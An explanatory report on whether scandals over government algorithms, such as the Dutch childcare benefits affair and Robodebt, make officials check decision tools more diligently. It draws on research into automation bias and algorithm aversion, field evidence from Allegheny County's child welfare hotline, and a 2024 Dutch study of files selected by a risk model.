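# Do Scandals over Government Algorithms Make Public Servants More Careful with Decision Tools?

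## What it means for an official to be more diligent with a decision tool

A decision tool is software that scores, ranks or flags cases and leaves the decision to an official. Government agencies use such tools to help decide which benefit claims to check, which tax returns to audit and which reports of child neglect to investigate. Some government algorithms have failed in public. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families, and Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful welfare debts by automatically averaging people's income. Officials who work with decision tools may have learned from such failures to check the tools' output better. They may instead have come to distrust the tools without checking them any better, or they may have carried on as before.

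### From score to decision

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how staff at the child welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a decision tool introduced in August 2016. When a caller reports possible abuse or neglect, two statistical models use county records to estimate how likely each child is to be placed in care outside the home and how likely someone is to call about the child again. The tool converts these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the call worker the highest one. The worker, who also has the caller's account and can open the underlying records, decides whether the county should investigate. If any child's placement score reaches 18, the tool labels the call a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it. Workers still dropped about a third of the calls with that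 label.

Other tools only flag cases for an official to review. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page, which explains how EU law classifies such systems, gives the example of software that scans benefit applications for signs of fraud. When it flags an application, a case handler judges whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission counts the software as high-risk even though a person decides, because the flag alone can bring scrutiny, delay or suspension. A diligent official can clear an application that the tool flagged wrongly, but may never see a fraudulent one that it missed.

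### Why law and policy rely on the official

Decision tools make mistakes, and the usual legal safeguard is the official who makes the final decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen emphasize the official's discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them rest on the assumption that the official will notice when the tool is wrong or when a person's circumstances do not fit its rules. Green argues that most research contradicts this assumption, though he acknowledges that the Allegheny staff did override many errors. In his view, the policies falsely reassure agencies that adopt faulty tools, and they let agencies and vendors shift the blame to junior staff.

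The best-known rule of the first type is Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them significantly. Read narrowly, the rule would not apply once an official had signed off the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) partly closed that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about a German company that sold credit scores to banks. Banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was poor. The court held that where the lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The judgment concerned a firm that scored people for someone else, so applying it to an agency that scores its own claimants requires further argument. But it makes the official's actual behaviour legally relevant,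 since a person who nearly always follows the score adds little protection.

The EU's AI Act goes further and explicitly addresses automation bias. Under the provision on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers of high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of this bias and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. Under the provision on the Commission's *Article 26* page, the agency must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For benefits tools, these duties start only on 2 December 2027, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act relies on awareness and on suppliers, and does too little about design and working context as causes of the bias. For example, an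 official who has ten minutes per file may know about automation bias but have no time to look for contrary evidence.

### What officials do with advice

Adherence means deciding as the tool recommends, such as rejecting a claim that the tool marked for rejection. An override means deciding against the recommendation, such as granting that claim after finding a valid childcare contract in the file. Either can be right or wrong, so Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, use four categories: following correct advice, following wrong advice, overriding wrong advice and overriding correct advice.

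Automation bias means following an automated tool despite contrary evidence, or not looking for such evidence. For example, a caseworker might cut a benefit because the tool flags undeclared income, even though the payslips in the file show none. The bias can also lead an official to overlook a problem because no alert appeared.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than the alternative. For example, an inspector who sees a tool miss one obvious fraud might go back to picking files by hand, even though that finds less fraud. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term and found that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. The participants saw the algorithm perform, but most officials only read or hear about a scandal,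 often one involving another agency's tool, so the finding may not apply to them.

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person. For example, an official might accept a fraud flag on an applicant with a foreign-sounding name but dismiss the same flag on one with a familiar name. Overrides can bias decisions similarly. Green cites studies of American courts in which judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

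*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, concludes that automation bias and algorithm aversion may need distinct remedies, and that reducing one does not automatically reduce the other. An official can follow bad advice in one file and reject good advice in the next. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the two problems as ends of one scale, but the experiment suggests that their relationship is more complicated. If they were simply ends of one scale, a scandal that pushed officials away from automation bias would at worst push them too far toward algorithm aversion.

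### Scepticism and diligence in numbers

A diligent official checks a tool's advice and so overrides it when it is wrong and follows it when it is right. A sceptical official is less willing to follow the tool in general, whether or not it is right in the case at hand. Suppose a tool gives 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong. An official's errors are the wrong recommendations they follow plus the right ones they override.

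| Official | Wrong advice overridden (of 10) | Right advice overridden (of 90) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Before a scandal | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| More sceptical afterwards | 6 | 30 | 34 |
| More diligent afterwards | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The sceptical official catches twice as many of the tool's mistakes as before but makes nearly four times as many errors. The tool is right nine times out of ten, so an official who overrides it more often across the board mostly rejects good advice. Only one in six of the sceptical official's overrides corrects a mistake, compared with eight in ten for the diligent official. An agency that counted only the mistakes its staff caught would record an improvement in both officials. If it measured only how often they followed the tool, it would record a fall from 95% to 64% for the sceptical official and to 90% for the diligent one.

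The arithmetic assumes that overriding wrong advice leads to the right decision. That holds when there are only two options, such as granting or refusing. It can fail when the official must also set an amount, because someone who rightly rejects the tool's figure may replace it with another wrong one.

The count also treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Stopping a family's income without cause may do far more harm than paying a doubtful claim. If following a wrong recommendation were more than about nine times as harmful as overriding a right one, the sceptical official would do less damage than the official before the scandal. Some people may weigh the harms of fraud accusations that way, and they would have some reason to favour scepticism. The diligent official does less damage than either of the others at any weighting.

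Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, formalize this distinction. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the tool's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They compare three payoffs. *R* is the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker who makes the best use of the information in each case. *Rm* is the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker who must keep to the person's actual reliance level, and *B* is the payoff the person achieves. *R* − *Rm* is the loss from following the tool too often or too seldom, and *Rm* − *B* is the loss from failing to tell when the tool's recommendation is better than the person's own. To make studies comparable, they divide both losses by the largest possible gain from combining person and tool, compared with using the better of the two alone.

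The same split roughly applies to the sceptical official, who overrides 36 recommendations. An official who recognised every wrong recommendation, but still had to override 36, would correct all 10 mistakes and spoil 26 good decisions. So 26 of the sceptical official's 34 errors come from overriding so often, and the other 8 from choosing the wrong files to override.

People can change how often they follow advice without getting better or worse at judging it. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 online participants to assess used-car prices with an AI system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the two separate assessments behind the combined advice. They followed the advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the system was right 75% of the time whether or not they did. They became no better at spotting its errors. The participants were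 not officials and the display made them more trusting, but a scandal could make officials follow advice less often without making them better at spotting errors.

### Three possible effects and the data each needs

A scandal could change what officials say about tools, whether agencies and their staff are willing to adopt them, and how well officials check a recommendation. A change in one of these doesn't imply a change in the others.

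Surveys can measure the first, stated attitude, if researchers ask officials the same questions before and after a scandal, but they cannot replace observing decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who decide with AI advice and stress that trust is an attitude while reliance is behaviour. People may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, for example because they have a large caseload.

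Willingness to adopt tools shows in what agencies buy, what they list in public registers, which tools they switch off, and what managers pick when an experiment offers them a tool or an alternative. The agency makes most of these choices, not the person handling the file. Switching off a bad tool may protect citizens very well, but it doesn't show that staff check the remaining tools more closely.

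Measuring how well officials check a tool requires records of individual cases that show the tool's recommendation, the official's decision and the correct answer. It helps to know what the official thought before seeing the recommendation, because otherwise it is unclear whether the official followed the tool or already agreed with it. The correct answer is usually the hardest part to obtain. In Allegheny County, a technical fault provided a partial substitute, because the tool miscalculated some of its inputs for a time and De-Arteaga and colleagues could later work out which scores had been wrong. Workers investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory in error.

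This is evidence that real officials distinguished wrong scores from correct ones, under a rule that made overrides awkward. The evidence is limited because "wrong" here means different from the score the model should have given, and that score may itself have misjudged the child's situation. The workers could also see the correct records and had learned the job before the tool arrived. Comparable data on officials are scarce, since 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices.

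### What a causal claim requires

A researcher needs a baseline from the same kind of officials to say that a scandal made them more diligent. If the baseline comes from students or the general public, the researcher could mistake a difference between groups for an effect of the scandal. In *What is Human in Judgment?* the military participants were less prone to automation bias than the public, without any scandal to explain it. Staff turnover creates a similar problem within one agency if sceptics leave or recruits arrive with different training.

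Comparing officials' behaviour with a baseline does not by itself rule out other explanations for a change. In Allegheny County, workers investigated 58% of the highest-risk calls before the county adopted the tool and 71% afterwards, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%. De-Arteaga and colleagues knew of no change in policy or in the type of calls at the time, so they attribute the shift to the tool. A scandal usually coincides with other changes. The agency may rewrite its rules, cut caseloads or repair the software in the same months, and if the software improves, a careful official will override it less.

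Isolating the scandal's effect therefore requires a comparison group of similar officials whom the scandal did not reach but who faced the other changes. Suppose the share of wrong advice that officials override rises from 30% to 60% in the affected agency and from 30% to 50% in the comparison agency. The scandal can then account for 10 percentage points of the rise, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The same comparison for right advice would show whether officials became more diligent or just more sceptical of the tool in general.

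People who haven't heard of a scandal are hard to find when it dominates the national news. Researchers can instead remind a random half of their participants of the scandal, which isolates the effect of the reminder beyond what participants already knew. If the reminder changes nothing, the scandal may have had no effect, or it may already have changed both halves.

Researchers also need several measurements before a scandal to see whether checking was already improving, and more afterwards to see whether any change lasts after news coverage fades. Each measurement must cover many files, because an official who handles 100 cases with the tool in the example meets only ten wrong recommendations, and a rise from three catches to five could easily be luck. Agencies may not keep the records long enough. Article 26 of the AI Act requires them to store a high-risk system's logs for at least six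 months, and an agency that kept them only that long could have deleted its baseline before anyone asked for it.

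## What was known before the scandals about people checking machine advice

Much of the early research on automation bias used flight simulators, because aircraft makers had handed many monitoring tasks to computers. The researchers divided the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid.

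### Errors with an automated aid

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people doing the same task with and without an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, describes the task. Eighty students used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka's team warned these students that the aid could fail but said the gauges and map were always right.

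Each student faced 100 events. The aid stayed silent on six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed (of the 6 on which the aid was silent) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.9 | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

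*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reported that students with a computer aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that each was wrong.

The aid still improved the overall result by five events in 100, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. A student who responded to its failures by ignoring it would probably have done worse. Having a low opinion of the aid did not guarantee that students would check it. On average, they guessed that it announced only 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, but they still relied on it.

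Professional pilots made similar errors. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit's alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. According to Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, yet they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

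Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 more students, some working alone and some in pairs. Having a partner made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "verify" to every instruction from the aid. Telling students that they must verify each instruction did not significantly help either. Students who were taught about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

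The result suggests that a well-reported scandal about people who trusted a wrong flag could make officials warier of wrong flags without making them any less likely to overlook cases the tool never flagged. However, the training described the error and the remedy precisely, and news coverage may be vague about both.

### Whether accountability makes people check

In the 1999 experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. If people check less because the machine seems to be in charge, making them answerable for the outcome should lead them to check more. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this result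 important for highly visible or elected decision-makers, such as judges. The result is also the main experimental reason to expect that public scrutiny will make officials more careful.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. In *Automation Bias*, an earlier simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and it may just mean that careful people also feel accountable.

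Later tests also gave mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 80% or 60% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students held accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not help.

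Telling people they are responsible may therefore do less to make them check machine advice than having them expect to answer for their accuracy. Officials resemble the pilots more than the students because they are trained and already sign their decisions. To make them more careful, a scandal would have to add to the responsibility they already feel, for example by making them expect an auditor or a court to ask why they followed the tool in a particular case.

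### Avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err

Since the 1950s, psychologists had found that simple statistical formulas usually predict outcomes such as academic success better than experts do. People nevertheless prefer human forecasts, and Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies with 2,367 participants in total to find out why.

In the first study, participants played a business school admissions officer. They used eight facts about each real applicant, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how well that person had later done compared with classmates. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Another group saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants.

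The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error in the admissions task and almost twice as much in a second task about air passenger numbers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 participants who saw both the model and a human perform, 83% saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to bet on it.

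Participants judged the model's errors more harshly than their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. Pride does not fully explain this, because the effect also appeared when participants chose between the model and a stranger. A belief that humans are more likely to be exactly right does not fully explain it either. In the largest study, among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to make perfect forecasts, 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had.

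### Two predictions about a scandal

Both lines of research suggest that officials will override a tool more often after a scandal, but they differ on whether officials will also reject correct advice. If a scandal works like accountability in the simulator, officials will check each file more closely. If it works like a visible error in the forecasting studies, they will lose confidence in the whole tool and reject correct advice along with wrong advice.

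The experiments also differed in how far participants could check the advice. Students in the simulator could check every instruction against gauges that were always right. In the forecasting studies, participants had to accept or reject the model before seeing its forecasts for the cases that counted, and nothing in an application could prove a particular forecast wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore measured willingness to adopt a tool, and their design could not have shown whether people became better at checking one.

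De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle establish the truth, from predictions about what someone will do. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in the former and algorithm aversion in the latter. Benefits work includes both. An official can check a flag for undeclared income against payslips, but cannot establish from the file whether a claimant with a high risk score will commit fraud next year. A scandal might therefore make officials more diligent with diagnostic tools and more sceptical of predictive ones.

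The public explanation of a failure may matter too. Officials elsewhere may feel more accountable if an inquiry blames their colleagues for approving whatever the computer produced, but they may mainly learn to distrust software if it blames the software. Neither set of experiments tested this, and most of their participants were students or online workers with no career at stake.

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

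The best field evidence on checking comes from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where no scandal had prompted staff to check more carefully. Database queries in the county's tool wrongly returned zeros for some facts about families, such as their past contact with child welfare services. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high. This fault offered a rare natural test, because no researcher could ethically have shown workers wrong scores about real children on purpose.

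De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. If workers had followed the tool blindly, calls with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of investigation, whether or not the score was right. Workers investigated the highest-risk calls as often when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low as when the tool had labelled the calls mandatory.

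The investigations mostly supported these decisions. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers who visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Offers of services are an imperfect measure, because they reflect another official's judgment and cover only the families that the county investigated.

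Workers were less successful when a call's score was too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated such calls about as often as calls correctly given the same score.

In a second paper, from 2022, De-Arteaga and colleagues reanalysed the fault with a stricter method, using regression to compare calls with the same correct score while allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The data covered 12,680 calls from before the tool was introduced and 10,946 from afterwards. They confirmed that workers compensated for scores that were too low. The odds that workers investigated such a call were about 1.7 times those for a call with the same correct score and no error. Once investigated, these calls were also more likely to lead to services or to a reopened case.

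The second paper gives a less favourable picture of how workers handled wrong "mandatory" labels. In the first paper, workers investigated wrongly labelled calls less often than labelled calls in general, which suggested that they recognised some of the errors. The second paper's regression compared wrongly labelled calls with similar calls that had no label, and found that workers investigated the wrongly labelled ones more often. Both findings can be true, because workers may have noticed that these calls were less serious and still let the label influence them. The need for a supervisor's approval may also have discouraged them from dropping a call. But there were only 41 wrongly labelled calls, and the difference was not significant by the researchers' strict standard.

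The second paper also revealed a weakness in both analyses. The errors were not random, since the researchers could partly predict their size from other facts about the case. Families whose scores were too low may have been at higher risk than even the correct score suggested. Workers may then have responded to worrying details in the call without noticing that the score was wrong. The result for the child would be the same, but the workers would have been using other information well rather than detecting the tool's errors.

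The hotline workers were good at finding serious cases that the tool had underrated, but less good at dismissing cases it had overrated. With benefits tools, that second skill protects families from false accusations of fraud. An official who sees only a flag and a short summary also has less information to check the flag against than the hotline workers had.

The workers' discretion did not widen racial gaps. After the tool arrived, they investigated 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls. If the county had investigated only the calls with the highest displayed scores, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the tool more readily for one group than the other. Judges using Kentucky's pretrial risk scores, by contrast, more often overrode low and moderate scores for Black defendants.

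### How officials describe their use of tools

Interviews with front-line officials suggest that blind obedience to decision tools is uncommon. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) asked officials whether they ignored their tools, deferred to them or combined them with their own judgment. The most common approach was to combine the two, which Snow calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool came second, and deference was rare.

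These are the officials' own accounts, and people may not notice or admit that they defer to a machine. The airline pilots also described a sound procedure that they had not followed. The interviews are more informative about why officials use or avoid a tool. Snow identified five influences: how well officials understand the tool, what they think of human judgment, whether they see value in the tool, whether they can modify it, and whether it matches their expectations. A scandal could easily make officials see less value in a tool, but it would not by itself help them understand how the tool works, so they might avoid it more without checking its advice any better.

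Officials also need enough freedom to act on their doubts. In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) reviewed research on decision tools at work and found that staff who used to decide alone often avoid using a new tool if they can, but accept its output without question if they have little say. Managers usually choose the tool, and they often expect faster decisions from staff who remain responsible for the result. After a scandal, an official in that position might trust the tool less but still follow it just as often.

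### Automation bias in 2026

Researchers now study automation bias in many uses of AI beyond the cockpit. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, links it to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio more cautiously describes early evidence that relying on current AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to trust the output without enough scrutiny.

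## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the files a model selected

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for registered childcare. About 583,000 households were receiving it when the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated how the government handled it. The Benefits Service (Dienst Toeslagen), then part of the tax administration, paid the money in advance and reclaimed it if parents turned out not to qualify.

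For years the agency often reclaimed the full amount over a small mistake. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), written answers from a committee of inquiry of the Dutch lower house, lists such mistakes, including a wrong date of birth, a missing signature and incomplete proof of payment.

### From the first reports to the government's resignation

The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published the first reports in September 2018. The reports described parents who had lost their benefit during a fraud investigation into a childcare agency, although nobody had shown that the parents had done anything wrong. Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible for the Benefits Service, resigned on 18 December 2019.

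The data protection authority published its investigation on 17 July 2020 and later decided to impose a fine (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). It ruled that the Benefits Service had used applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, partly as an indicator in a computer model that chose applications for checking. On 17 December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), its report on the affair. The government of Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned on 15 January 2021.

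At that point the public knew that the model had used nationality, but knew little about how it worked. The finance ministry did not explain it to parliament until November 2021, after a critical report by Amnesty International. Officials elsewhere in government who wanted to learn from the model's failure therefore had little information about it in the first months after the resignation.

### How the model chose applications

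The Benefits Service introduced the risk classification model under heavy political pressure. On 21 April 2013 a television programme reported that people from Bulgaria were defrauding the benefits system. According to *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of the Tweede Kamer's parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy, senior managers decided four days later to speed up work on a model that the consultancy Deloitte had proposed. Staff developed it further, tested it and put it into use over a single long weekend, without assessing its effects on privacy.

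The model covered rent benefit and childcare benefit. The Ministerie van Financiën's letter *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) explained to parliament how it worked. Staff supplied a list of possible risk indicators and thousands of applications that caseworkers had already judged correct or incorrect. The model then calculated which indicators best separated the two groups and gave those more weight. For example, if applications from families living far from their childcare provider contained more errors, a distance above some threshold raised the score.

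The indicators covered both the application and the applicant. One indicator for rent benefit was whether the stated rent was divisible by ten, which might mean that the applicant had guessed instead of copying the figure from the contract. Others were the applicant's income, benefit debts, single parenthood and whether they had Dutch nationality. Being a foreign national raised the score. The agency removed the nationality indicator for childcare benefit in October 2018 and for rent benefit after April 2019, by which time it predicted little.

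Every month, before the agency paid out, the model gave each draft decision a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The agency automatically removed some applications, such as those with a pending objection, and sent the highest-scoring of the rest to caseworkers. It sent as many as its staff could handle, so the same score might lead to a check in one month and not in another.

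The caseworker compared the application with the legal conditions and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. A new applicant received nothing until the check was over, which sometimes took months. Someone who had asked for an increase kept receiving the old amount during the check. The agency could wrongly cut the benefit if the applicant did not send the documents or if it failed to record them properly.

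The ministry says that the caseworkers knew neither the score nor the reason for the check. In Allegheny County, by contrast, call workers saw the tool's score before they decided. The Dutch model selected files for caseworkers to examine but did not recommend a decision, so they could not follow a wrong score, which is what automation bias usually involves.

The caseworkers may still have known that a file was suspect. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2022), a government analysis of the model's results, found that the agency's system listed the selected cases under the heading "high risk". It also found that a screening team had added the scores to its own assessments of possible abuse and could pass this information to the department that reviewed applications by hand. Some caseworkers could have learned a score that way, but the analysis does not show how often this happened.

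The caseworkers' decisions also shaped the model, because the agency used the applications they had reviewed as new examples of correct and incorrect applications. If caseworkers rejected applications over trivial mistakes, the model would become better at finding people likely to make such mistakes. The agency sometimes added randomly chosen applications, which could make the model less likely to keep selecting the same kinds of people, but caseworkers judged those applications by the same strict standards.

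### What happened to the selected applications

The Benefits Service later counted almost 93,000 applications that the model had selected, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. Caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of cases. The applicants lodged 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals. These figures come from *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the agency's study of how its staff treated the people selected.

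Caseworkers left unchanged or raised 30–40% of the benefits the model selected, but that alone does not show that they checked well. Nobody has established how many of the cuts were right, and the published figures do not include the share of randomly chosen applications that caseworkers would have cut. The low number of objections is weak evidence that the cuts were right, because many people may not have understood the decision or known how to challenge it.

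In a second *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (December 2021), the ministry acknowledged that the agency had applied the law strictly until October 2019, which made cuts more likely. A caseworker who found that a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution could treat the entire claim as unjustified, then stop the benefit or demand the money back. A high success rate could therefore mean that the model was good at finding small mistakes with large consequences.

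The model also accounts for only part of the scandal. The government has recognised tens of thousands of victims, and only about 5,500 of them were among the more than 80,000 people the model selected. Many other parents came under suspicion because they used a childcare provider that a special anti-fraud team was investigating. The ministry first told parliament that these investigations had not used the model, but the 2022 analysis showed that the screening team's assessments, including the scores, could reach the investigators.

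### The study of 2,400 files

In 2024 the Benefits Service compared the model's cases with cases that had reached caseworkers in other ways. The sample contained 1,200 files the model selected and 1,200 others, divided equally between the two benefits and across the years. The evidence comes from the agency's own records, but it concerns what officials actually did.

For childcare benefit, the comparison files came from a procedure called "high benefit, high risk", which selected applications above a certain amount. For rent benefit, they came from people a caseworker had previously marked for manual checks of any later change. Agency staff who had never handled cases selected by the model recorded each step in the files without judging whether it was right. Professors Rick van Baaren, a psychologist, and Peter van der Heijden, a statistician, supervised the work.

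| Step in the file | Childcare, model | Childcare, comparison | Rent, model | Rent, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff sent a letter asking for information | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 | 423 of 600 | 12 of 600 |
| Applicant did not reply fully | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 | 186 of 423 | 7 of 12 |
| Staff then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 | 44 of 186 | 4 of 7 |
| Staff phoned the applicant or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 | 44 of 600 | 6 of 600 |
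| Staff added a "treat differently" flag | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 | 214 of 600 | 90 of 600 |

A "treat differently" flag sent every later application or change from the flagged person to a caseworker. The instructions did not specify exactly when to add a flag, so caseworkers had to use their own judgment. The flag led to a new request for evidence in only 7 of the 233 flagged childcare files the model selected and in none of the 186 in the comparison group.

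The agency reported finding no sign of harsher treatment after selection by the model. On some measures, the cases the model selected did better. Among childcare applicants who had not replied fully, 32% of those selected by the model received a reminder, compared with 7% in the comparison group. Few cases in either group were registered in a fraud database within a year: 28 of the 1,200 selected by the model and 34 of the 1,200 in the comparison group.

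### How far the study supports its conclusion

The agency chose its files by outcome. For each benefit and each method of selection, it took 100 files where caseworkers had stopped the benefit, 100 with a large reduction, 100 with a smaller one, 100 with no change and 100 with an increase. The last 100 came from recognised victims of the scandal. The agency could therefore compare how staff had reached similar outcomes, but not how often each outcome occurred. If staff had stopped the benefit in 30% of the model's cases and 10% of the others, the sample would still have contained 100 stopped benefits from each.

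The study therefore cannot show whether being selected by the model made a bad outcome more likely. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar applications that reached caseworkers with and without the model's involvement, ideally through a random draw.

The agency acknowledged that the comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable. Caseworkers had often checked these people shortly before and still had the information they needed, so they sent only 12 letters. The agency still included this group in some of its totals. It reported phone contact in 140 of the model's 1,200 files and 83 of the other 1,200, and presented the difference as a point in the model's favour. Two thirds of that difference comes from the rent files. For childcare alone the figures are 96 and 77, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

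The childcare comparison is better, but those files had also been through a high-risk selection, which according to the parliamentary inquiry picked out anyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year. Parents on low incomes receive the largest benefits, so it mostly selected poor families. Excluding files chosen because they belonged to recognised victims, 29% of the people in both childcare groups were later recognised as victims. The study therefore found that the model's cases fared no worse than another group the agency had often treated badly.

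In a note attached to the study, the professors supported its findings but similarly warned that staff might have been needlessly harsh in all the groups. They recommended research into the causes, including work instructions, leadership, bias and the mix of correct and incorrect applications that each caseworker receives. That mix could matter a great deal when a model selects the files, because a caseworker who finds mistakes in most files may come to expect them in the next one, even without seeing a score.

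Having agency staff record the data is a smaller problem, because most entries were simple facts, such as whether a letter existed. But the staff knew the study's purpose, and the professors were not entirely independent reviewers, since they chaired the working group and helped design the research. The files also contained only what caseworkers had written down. The agency found no references to nationality in them and concluded that nationality had played no part in the manual checks. Yet the data protection authority had found that staff looked at applicants' nationality on screen while reviewing selected applications, so a caseworker could have been influenced by it without mentioning it in the file.

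The comparison left out some of the most serious consequences. The agency labelled some people as having acted with "intent or gross negligence", which could bar them from an affordable repayment plan. Of the 26,054 childcare cases the model selected, 3,085 (12%) later received this label, compared with only 1% of the rent cases it selected. For a time, staff applied the label automatically to debts above a certain amount, which may explain part of the gap. The agency had no matching figures for the comparison groups, so the study cannot show whether the model's cases received the label more often.

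### What the detailed results show

The "treat differently" flags look less reassuring when broken down by outcome than they do in total. Among childcare files in which caseworkers had reduced or stopped the benefit, they flagged 166 of the 300 cases the model selected and 95 of the 300 comparison cases. Among files in which they had left the benefit unchanged or raised it, they flagged 10 of the model's 200 cases and 47 of the 200 comparison cases.

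These differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance. Among people the model selected, those who lost money were much more likely to face manual checks later, and those who passed the check were less likely to. The agency mentioned the higher number of flags but gave it little weight because the flags rarely led to further requests for evidence.

The model may not have caused the difference. Large childcare claims went to a caseworker anyway under the "high benefit, high risk" procedure, so a flag would often have added little. The two groups of applicants may also have differed in ways the study did not measure. Still, caseworkers chose whether to use the flag, and it is the clearest sign in the study that the two groups received different treatment.

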